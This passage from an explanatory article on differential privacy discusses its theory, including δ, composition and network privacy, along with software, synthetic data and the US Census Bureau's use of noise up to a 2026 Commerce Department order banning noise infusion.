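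Nobody could run this method on a real data set, because it searches over all possible data sets. Four months later, Zou's *Pure Differentially Private Query Release via Laplace Input Smoothing* (2026) reached the same rate with an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in n, N and k. Zou adds Laplace noise to a few randomly chosen cells of the table of records before the selection begins. Ignoring constants, the new rate reduces the number of people required for a target error of 5 per cent about twentyfold. But the constant in Fitzsimons's proof is about 350, so for a billion counts on 40 attributes at ε = 0.1, the bound guarantees nothing useful below about 750 million people.

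### How large δ can safely be

Dwork and Smith noted that 1/n² is very small when n is large, and asked whether allowing a δ of that size would be reasonable and whether it would make difficult tasks easy.

A δ of about 1/n is too large, because it permits publishing one randomly chosen record. A smaller δ makes such exposures rarer but does not rule them out. Suppose a data holder publishes each person's record with probability δ, independently of the others. Changing one record then alters the probability of any set of outputs by at most δ, so the procedure satisfies (0, δ)-differential privacy, yet it exposes nδ people on average. With 10,000 people, the chance that it exposes anyone is about 1 per cent at δ = 10⁻⁶ and about one in 10,000 at δ = 1/n². Adding Gaussian noise never publishes a record outright, but a procedure that does can satisfy the same definition.

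Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, worked out what δ means for an attacker with arbitrary outside knowledge. They compared the attacker's conclusions after the real release with the conclusions the same attacker would draw if one person's record had been replaced by a default value. If δ is below about ε²/n, the probability that the attacker assigns to any statement differs between the two cases by at most

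exp(3ε) − 1 + 2√(nδ),

except with probability 4√(nδ). For 10,000 people at ε = 0.1, a δ of 10⁻⁶ narrowly fails the theorem's condition. At δ = 1/n² = 10⁻⁸ the theorem applies, and the attacker's probabilities differ by at most 0.37, with a 4 per cent chance of failure. That is a weak guarantee for a small survey, although it improves with n: for a million people and δ = 1/n², the chance of failure is 0.4 per cent.

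In return, a positive δ allows Gaussian noise and lets losses cancel across rounds. This reduces the noise by a factor of 2.7 for 100 counts and 27 for 10,000 counts. After Zou's result, the advantage is smaller for very large sets of queries. There, a positive δ reduces the number of people needed by a factor of about √(log N/log(1/δ)), which at δ = 10⁻⁶ is 1.4 for 40 attributes and 7 for 1,000 attributes.

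But once δ is positive, making it larger reduces the noise only a little. In the agency's example, raising δ from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ lowers the noise only from about 740 to 530, and Steinke and Ullman's lower bound rules out a much larger reduction for simple averages. So for counting queries, an agency has little reason to accept a δ as large as 1/n² when a far smaller one requires only modestly more noise.

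### The two-hospital test

Dwork and Smith also asked what it means not to provide differential privacy, and how bad it is if a procedure aims for ε but achieves only 2ε. At ε = 0.1, one person can change the probability of an outcome by at most about 11 per cent, and doubling ε raises that limit to about 22 per cent. At ε = ln 3, doubling ε raises the limit from a factor of three to a factor of nine. Dwork and Smith then asked whether a weaker definition could remain meaningful against attackers with arbitrary outside information and, if not, what outside information a realistic definition should cover.

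Dwork and Smith proposed a minimum test of privacy. If a patient visits two hospitals and each independently publishes information about its patients, the two releases together should not compromise the patient's privacy. Many older methods fail this test. Suppose each hospital groups patients by age and postcode and publishes only the list of diagnoses in each group. The list for the patient's group contains asthma, diabetes and HIV at one hospital, and HIV, cancer and epilepsy at the other. Either list alone leaves three possibilities, but anyone who knows that the patient went to both hospitals for the same condition can work out that it is HIV. Differential privacy passes the test because if each release is ε-differentially private, the combined privacy loss is at most 2ε, even if the hospitals never coordinate.

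In their January 2009 draft, Dwork and Smith also asked about a much weaker condition, "Finite Differential Privacy", which the published article left out. It requires only that every possible output could arise from every possible data set, however improbably. A hospital could satisfy it by publishing its true records with probability 0.999999 and a random set of records otherwise. Two such releases combined still satisfy the condition, but the first has almost certainly revealed patients' diagnoses already, so composition is useful only when the definition limits how much each release reveals.

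### Better accounting for repeated releases

The most successful alternatives still compare data sets with and without a person, but change how they measure the difference. For any output, the privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between that output's probabilities under the two data sets. Basic composition adds up the worst possible loss from each release, but the actual losses vary at random, and over many releases some cancel.

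Concentrated differential privacy, which Dwork and Guy Rothblum proposed in 2016 and Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke refined the same year, takes advantage of this. It requires the loss to be no more spread out than a normal variable with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. When a data holder makes several releases, their values of ρ add up. For k counts with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, ρ is k/(2σ²), and Dwork and colleagues give the conversion

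ε = ρ + 2√(ρ log(1/δ)).

At ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this gives ρ = 0.00018. For 100 counts, σ is then 527, which is the figure of about 530 in the agency's example. If the agency instead set ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁸ for each count and added these values across the 100 counts, the same conversion would give a σ of about 6,100 for each count.

Rényi differential privacy, which Ilya Mironov introduced in 2017, limits the average of a chosen power of the probability ratio. It suits procedures whose losses do not behave like a normal variable. For a given power, the limits add up over releases. Gaussian differential privacy, which Jinshuo Dong, Aaron Roth and Weijie Su introduced in 2019, requires that detecting a person's presence be at least as hard as telling a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean μ, both with variance 1. Two releases with parameters μ₁ and μ₂ have a combined parameter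 of √(μ₁² + μ₂²). This description is exact for Gaussian noise, whereas the conversion from ρ somewhat overstates the privacy loss. Exact accounting reduces the noise the agency needs from 527 to about 363 per count for the same guarantee.

All three definitions pass the two-hospital test. They make no assumption about what the attacker knows, and each has a rule that limits the combined privacy loss from independent releases.

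### Limiting what the attacker knows

In Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala's Pufferfish framework, from 2012, the data holder specifies which facts are secret, which pairs of secrets an attacker must not be able to tell apart, and what the attacker might believe about the data beforehand. For each of those possible beliefs, the release must not change the odds between two paired secrets by more than a factor of exp(ε). This requirement can be stricter than differential privacy if people's records are correlated, as in a family or a social network. It can also be weaker, because the attacker's own uncertainty may reduce the amount of noise needed.

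An attacker's uncertainty about the data may no longer protect people after a second release. Suppose the framework's list includes only attackers who know very little about anyone's health. An exact count of HIV cases in a large town might then qualify as private, because uncertainty about everyone else hides each resident's status. An exact count that leaves out one particular resident might also qualify. Subtracting the second count from the first reveals that resident's status.

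Pufferfish definitions therefore do not pass the test in general. In *Open Problems On Rigorous Notions of Privacy* (2012), a list from a workshop at the research centre DIMACS, Machanavajjhala stated that losses add up if the definition compares a procedure's outputs on a fixed set of pairs of data sets, as differential privacy does. He asked for a full description of the definitions that compose in this way. A hospital that uses a Pufferfish definition outside this class would need to know what other hospitals publish, which the test was meant to make unnecessary.

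### Limiting the attacker's computing time

Assuming a limit on an attacker's computing power is safer, since ordinary encryption already depends on that assumption. In discussing noise for general queries, Dwork and Smith described a case in which this assumption greatly reduces the noise. Two parties each hold a list of 0s and 1s and want to know the inner product, the number of positions in which both lists have a 1. If the lists show which residents of a city attended each of two hospitals, the inner product is the number who attended both. Neither hospital wants to reveal its list to the other.

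Mironov, Omkant Pandey, Omer Reingold and Salil Vadhan had found a protocol whose error does not depend on the length of the lists. The hospitals can use cryptography to imitate a trusted third party that computes the inner product and adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.1 the noise has a standard deviation of 14, whatever the city's population. The privacy guarantee holds only against attackers who cannot break the cryptography. According to the article, it was an open question whether any protocol could do as well against attackers with unlimited computing time.

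Without cryptography, one hospital could flip each entry of its list with a probability of 47.5 per cent and send the result to the other, which would correct for the flips on average. This is private at ε = 0.1, but the standard deviation of the resulting estimate grows with the square root of the number of residents the other hospital treated. For 5,000 residents, it is about 700.

Andrew McGregor, Mironov, Toniann Pitassi, Reingold, Talwar and Vadhan proved in 2010 that no protocol can do much better. Differential privacy ensures that each entry of either list is still hard to predict from the hospitals' messages, even for someone who knows the rest of that list. If the two lists were independent before the exchange, they also remain independent given the messages. McGregor and colleagues showed that the messages therefore cannot determine the inner product of two such lists more accurately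 than to within about √n, up to a logarithmic factor. This settled the article's question in the negative, because protection against attackers with unlimited computing power requires an error of about √n, while a constant error is enough against attackers with realistic computing power.

In 2022 Iftach Haitner, Noam Mazor, Jad Silbak and Eliad Tsfadia showed that any two-party protocol that substantially beats the √n limit can be turned into a method for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a public channel. The hospitals therefore cannot avoid the noise without cryptographic assumptions as strong as those behind public-key encryption.

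## Software, social networks, synthetic data and the census

The agenda's last three questions concern tools and data that statisticians use every day. Dwork and Smith wanted private versions of the algorithms in R and SAS, partly because they expected that trying to build them would show theorists what to work on next.

### Private software for statisticians

The closest thing to that library is OpenDP, an open-source project that began at Harvard University. Analysts can use it from R or Python to build a calculation out of small steps, such as clipping incomes to a range, summing them and adding noise. For each step, OpenDP has a rule for how much one person's record can change the result, and it combines these rules to work out ε for the whole calculation.

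Such software can fail to protect privacy even when it follows the correct formulas. Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that the usual way of drawing Laplace noise on a computer breaks the guarantee. Computers can represent only some real numbers, so certain outputs are possible for one true answer and impossible for a neighbouring one. An attacker who sees such an output can rule out the neighbouring answer. OpenDP draws its noise in ways that avoid this.

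R users can also use DPpack, by Spencer Giddens and Fang Liu, which covers means, variances, quantiles, histograms, and linear and logistic regression. Its regressions return coefficients without standard errors. SAS bought the software of the synthetic data company Hazy in 2024 and sells a synthetic data generator that can use differential privacy, but SAS's standard procedures for regression and survival analysis have no private versions. None of these products has much support for survey weights, multilevel models or the plots analysts use to check a model.

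Andrés Barrientos, Aaron Williams, Joshua Snoke and Claire Bowen tested whether differentially private methods were good enough for policy research. They ran the methods on Internal Revenue Service tax data and on the Current Population Survey, a household survey of jobs and incomes, and compared the results with those of ordinary analyses. They also adapted some regression methods to return standard errors. The methods worked for simple statistics about one variable, but struggled to produce accurate regression estimates and confidence intervals.

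A regression with ten explanatory variables depends on 65 sums, 55 of products among the explanatory variables (including squares) and ten of products with the outcome. If every variable lies between −1 and 1, one person can change each sum by up to 1. At ε = 1, the Laplace mechanism then adds noise with a standard deviation of about 92 to each sum. Suppose one variable is 1 for the 100 members of a group in a sample of 10,000 and 0 for everyone else. The sum of its squares is 100, so the noise is almost as large as the sum. Estimating the group's effect involves dividing by a quantity close to that noisy sum, so the estimate can be wildly wrong.

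### Hiding a friendship or hiding a person

A friendship in a social network involves two people, unlike a row in a table, which describes one. Dwork and Smith mentioned one possible definition of privacy for networks, "relation" privacy, which hides whether any single connection exists. Researchers now call this edge privacy. Node privacy is stricter because it hides a person and all their connections.

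Suppose a data holder wants to publish the number of friendships in a network of 10,000 people, at ε = 0.1, and the true number is 50,000. Under edge privacy, the sensitivity is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 14. But someone with 500 friends accounts for 500 edges, so the guarantee for that person's data as a whole weakens to a factor of exp(50), which is no protection. Under node privacy, one new person could add up to 10,000 friendships, so the Laplace mechanism would need noise with a standard deviation of about 141,000, nearly three times the true number.

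In 2013 Shiva Kasiviswanathan, Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith found a way to limit the influence of well-connected people. To count friendships, they used a flow problem in which each person can send at most D units and receive at most D, and each friendship can carry one unit in each direction. If nobody has more than D friends, half the largest possible flow is exactly the number of friendships. In any network, adding a person changes that figure by at most D. Deleting everyone with more than D friends before counting would not guarantee this, because one new person can push many others over the limit and cause them to be deleted too.

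With D = 100, the noise has a standard deviation of 1,414, or about 3 per cent of the true number. If some people have more than 100 friends, the flow may leave out some of their friendships and the answer will be too low. Choosing D is therefore similar to choosing where to clip incomes.

Other network statistics are harder to release privately. In a network of 10,000 people, one friendship can complete a triangle with each of the other 9,998, so even edge privacy requires a lot of noise for counting triangles unless the data holder uses a method such as smooth sensitivity. One or two wrong records can drastically change the diameter, which is the longest of the shortest paths between any two people.

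Theorists have since moved from estimating single counts to estimating whole models. In a stochastic block model, people belong to hidden groups, and the chance that two people are connected depends only on their groups. Christian Borgs, Jennifer Chayes, Smith and Ilias Zadik worked out in 2018 how accurately a node-private method could estimate such models, but their method took exponential time. In 2024 Hongjie Chen and colleagues matched the best known accuracy in polynomial time for any fixed number of groups, though their algorithm is much too slow for a real social network.

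Social scientists have mostly had to accept a guarantee closer to edge privacy. In 2020 Facebook and Social Science One, a project that gives academics access to company data, released more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million web links. These are counts of the people in each country, age group and month who viewed, shared or clicked on a link. Facebook added Gaussian noise to hide individual actions, and scaled it to also protect the full activity of all but the most active users. Georgina Evans and Gary King showed that an ordinary regression on such counts gives biased coefficients. They could correct the bias because Facebook had disclosed how much noise it added.

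### Synthetic records

Wasserman had said that statisticians would rather have a data set than a server that answers queries. Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan proved in 2011 that, if standard cryptography is secure, no polynomial-time algorithm can always turn records of yes-or-no attributes into private synthetic records that roughly preserve the table for every pair of attributes.

Their proof fills the data set with digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. They encode each signature so that it can be checked with many small tests, each on a few attributes. The tables show that the real records pass these tests. Synthetic records that match the tables must therefore include one that passes nearly all the tests, and the encoding lets a valid signature be recovered from that record. An efficient algorithm cannot forge a new signature, so one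 that generates such synthetic records must have copied a signature from a real person's record.

The obstacle is specific to synthetic data. With 40 attributes there are only 780 pairs, and a data holder can easily publish a noisy table for each. Finding records that agree with all the tables is the hard part. Real surveys are also not full of encoded signatures, so the theorem does not rule out methods that work on most actual data.

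The most successful methods start from a few well-chosen tables. Ryan McKenna, Gerome Miklau and Daniel Sheldon developed one called MST, an earlier version of which won a 2018 competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It works as follows:

1. Count the values of each attribute separately and add Gaussian noise.
2. Privately choose pairs of attributes that are strongly related, so that the pairs link all the attributes in a tree.
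3. Count the combinations of values for each chosen pair, again with noise.
4. Fit a distribution that matches these tables and assumes as little as possible about everything else.
5. Draw synthetic records from that distribution.

AIM, a later method from the same group, repeatedly looks for the table that its current model fits worst, measures it and refits the model. With both methods, the synthetic data may show little or no trace of a relationship that none of the measured tables captured.

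Analysts also get wrong confidence intervals if they treat synthetic records as real. Suppose a survey of 10,000 people estimates a share near one half, the privacy noise has a standard deviation of 50 people, and the generator then draws 10,000 synthetic records. The original sampling, the noise and the second round of sampling each contribute an error of about 0.5 percentage points. Standard software accounts for only one of these errors, so its 95 per cent interval contains the true share about 74 per cent of the time. Generating more records makes this worse. With 100,000 synthetic records, the interval shrinks to about a third of its width but most of the error remains, so the interval contains the true share only 33 per cent of the time.

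One remedy is to publish several synthetic data sets and use the differences between them to widen the confidence intervals. Ossi Räisä and colleagues did this in 2023 with a generator that models the privacy noise, but the method takes a lot of computation when there are many variables.

### Rough data as a guide to real queries

Dwork and Smith described a more modest use for synthetic data that Frank McSherry had suggested, which was to produce crude synthetic records with little privacy loss and let analysts use them only to decide which queries to send to the real data. They pointed to a similar service at Cornell University, run by the economists John Abowd and Lars Vilhuber.

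Statisticians now call such a service a validation server. The Census Bureau offers one with its SIPP Synthetic Beta, which contains synthetic versions of survey answers linked to tax and benefit records. A researcher writes and debugs a program on the synthetic file, and Bureau staff then run it on the confidential data and check the results before releasing them. Errors in the synthetic file slow the researcher's work but do not end up in the published findings.

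The staff's checks don't satisfy differential privacy, however, and nobody adds up the total privacy loss across projects. The Urban Institute, a research organization in Washington, has built a prototype for tax data that is closer to McSherry's proposal because it replaces manual review with automatic noisy answers. Such a prototype can only be as good as the private regressions it runs, and Barrientos and his co-authors found those inadequate.

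### The Census Bureau adopts the definition

The Bureau was already using a form of differential privacy when the 2009 article appeared. OnTheMap, a public website that shows where people live and work, had used it since 2008. Ashwin Machanavajjhala, Daniel Kifer, Abowd, Johannes Gehrke and Vilhuber designed the method, which replaces workers' home locations with synthetic ones. They used a variant of (ε, δ)-differential privacy with an ε of 8.6, which allows one person's data to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of more than 5,000.

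Abowd later became the Bureau's chief scientist and led the adoption of differential privacy for the 2020 Census. His team had tried to reconstruct individual records from the tables of the 2010 Census, which the Bureau had protected mainly by swapping households between areas. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that guessing at random would also produce many matches, because most people resemble their neighbours. In 2023 Abowd and colleagues replied with results for people unlike their neighbours. They had perfectly reconstructed every record in 70 per cent of census blocks. Within those blocks, an attacker could infer with 95 per cent accuracy the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from the majority on their block.

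For the 2020 redistricting data, the Bureau added noise to counts for the nation, states, counties and smaller areas, down to single blocks, but kept state populations exact. It then adjusted the noisy counts so that none was negative and smaller areas added up to larger ones. The final ε was 17.14 for the tables about people and another 2.47 for those about housing. The first figure alone corresponds to a factor of about 28 million, which is a worst-case limit on everything in the release combined. Protection for a single detail, such as which block within a neighbourhood someone lives on, is stronger, but the formal guarantee is still much weaker than what Dwork and Smith had proposed.

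### Whether the noise did harm

In 2021 Christopher Kenny, Shiro Kuriwaki, Cory McCartan and colleagues simulated redistricting with trial data the Bureau had produced from the 2010 Census. They found that the Bureau's process tended to undercount racially and politically mixed precincts, and argued that this would make it hard to draw districts of equal population. In experiments the same year, however, Aloni Cohen, Moon Duchin, JN Matthews and Bhushan Suwal found that errors in small areas mostly cancelled within districts and that analysts could still detect racially polarized voting.

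The Bureau pointed out that the trial data used an ε of about 10 for the tables about people, and it raised ε before the final release. Members of Kenny's group later reported, in 2024, that the 2020 method was about as accurate as the swapping used in earlier censuses. The errors from both methods were generally no larger than other census errors, but could be substantial in places with few people. This is the strongest evidence on the question, partly because it came from critics of the first version.

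Small-area researchers had similar worries. In 2020, Alexis Santos-Lozada, Jeffrey Howard and Ashton Verdery found that early trial data distorted death rates, especially for minorities and rural areas, but those data used a much lower ε than the final release. In 2022, Ryan Steed and colleagues estimated that ordinary errors in poverty counts misdirected about $1.06 billion in one federal school-funding programme, and that adding noise at ε = 0.1 would misdirect about $50 million more. Noise of this size matters far less for a programme that uses counts for whole school districts than for someone studying a single village.

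### The order of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees the Census Bureau, banned the method. The Department of Commerce's order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), covers everything the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis disseminate. It forbids "noise infusion", which it defines as adding random values to entries in a data set. The agencies are to prefer coarsening, such as rounding, grouping or reporting ranges. They may suppress values only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability.

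In the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, officials said the ban includes record swapping and synthetic data. It does not apply to products already published, or to work that outside researchers publish from the Bureau's secure data centres. According to Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026), the Bureau may still approve probabilistic rounding, in which chance decides whether a number is rounded up or down, though not for the 2030 Census. McSherry's use of synthetic data is also still allowed. Researchers may develop code on synthetic records for a validation server, and Brookings' *What's the noise?* lists the SIPP Synthetic Beta among the exempt products.

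The order makes accurate and objective information the Department's primary goal but doesn't explain what is wrong with noise. The Census Bureau later cited concerns that noise had made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. Officials have also said that the advanced methods are hard to explain (Quinterno, *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*) and that users can at least see coarsening and suppression. They have a point, since a reader can see a blank cell but cannot tell how far noise has moved a particular count. But an agency can publish the distribution of its noise, and analysts can then allow for it, as Evans and King did with Facebook's data.

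Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a post that other leading researchers co-signed, argued that the order will produce less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. The ban covers much more than differential privacy, because the Bureau has swapped census records since 1990 and added noise to its Quarterly Workforce Indicators since 2002. Dwork and her co-signers also called the order political. They quoted the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by White House budget director Russell Vought, which had complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship from the census.

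One of their examples concerns a county with two towns, each of which has one brewery and one bottling company. To avoid publishing a figure for any single business, the agency publishes only totals for each town and for each industry across both towns. But two of the four companies are publicly owned. If the North Bend brewery's staff numbers are public, anyone can subtract them from North Bend's total and learn how many people the private bottling company employs. This aggregation is a form of coarsening, as was the grouping by age and postcode that failed the two-hospital test. Dwork and Smith noted in 2009 that a suppressed cell may also be informative, because one person's record can determine whether the cell appears.

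Five associations of population researchers and data users objected within two weeks, in PAA's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). Even critics of the 2020 Census methods were worried, according to APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026). Their worry is consistent with their earlier criticism, because a researcher who found the noise in small counties too large has little to gain if the Bureau stops publishing figures for those counties.

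### The Boston meeting and after

Census leaders answered questions about the order for more than an hour on 2 August 2026, at the Joint Statistical Meetings in Boston. George Cook, the acting director, described it as "a fairly blunt statement" that the Bureau will publish more or less what it collects. Hart, who attended, reported that the Bureau's interpretation of its confidentiality law had not changed and that reconstructing individual responses remained unacceptable. If the Bureau must provide the same protection with fewer methods, it has to publish less detail. Michael Hawes, who chaired the session, said that consequences were "unavoidable."

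Accounts of the meeting differ on how much data will be lost. Hart wrote that the Bureau would not discontinue any products. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, which relied on audience members' notes, reported that officials had confirmed entire data sets would disappear. Both accounts could be true if every series continues but loses some of its tables.

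Hawes also called the balance between accuracy and confidentiality "inherently a policy decision", and Hart complained that Bureau staff had long presented the choice of ε as a technical matter. Dwork and Smith had likewise called it a social question in 2009. But the order removes the method that uses ε instead of choosing a different value for it, and Hart listed what will replace formal privacy accounting among the questions the Bureau had yet to answer.

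The first visible effect was delay. On 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) said it could not yet set a date for the 2025 one-year estimates from the American Community Survey, its largest household survey, because it was still looking for methods that complied with the new policy. In September the Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, wrote to the Secretary to ask for a timely release, and the American Statistical Association was among those that signed. The estimates came out on 29 October, the survey's first under the policy, as CTData (2026) noted. The five-year estimates, which cover places of every size and normally appear in December, are also late. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards a release in January 2027, and gave no reason for the date.

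These five-year estimates matter most to small places. Quinterno pointed out that 59 per cent of North Carolina's municipalities have no more than 2,500 residents. The survey will not comply fully with the order until 2029. OnTheMap and the other products built on state employment records will keep using noise until about a dozen states revise their agreements with the Bureau, which require it.

The 2030 Census has no such exemption. Abowd, who has left the Bureau, said in NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) that coarsening would drastically reduce the detail in the redistricting data. He was "pretty sure" most political mapmakers would find the result unusable. The Bureau plans to publish a trial version in mid-2027 and ask for comments.
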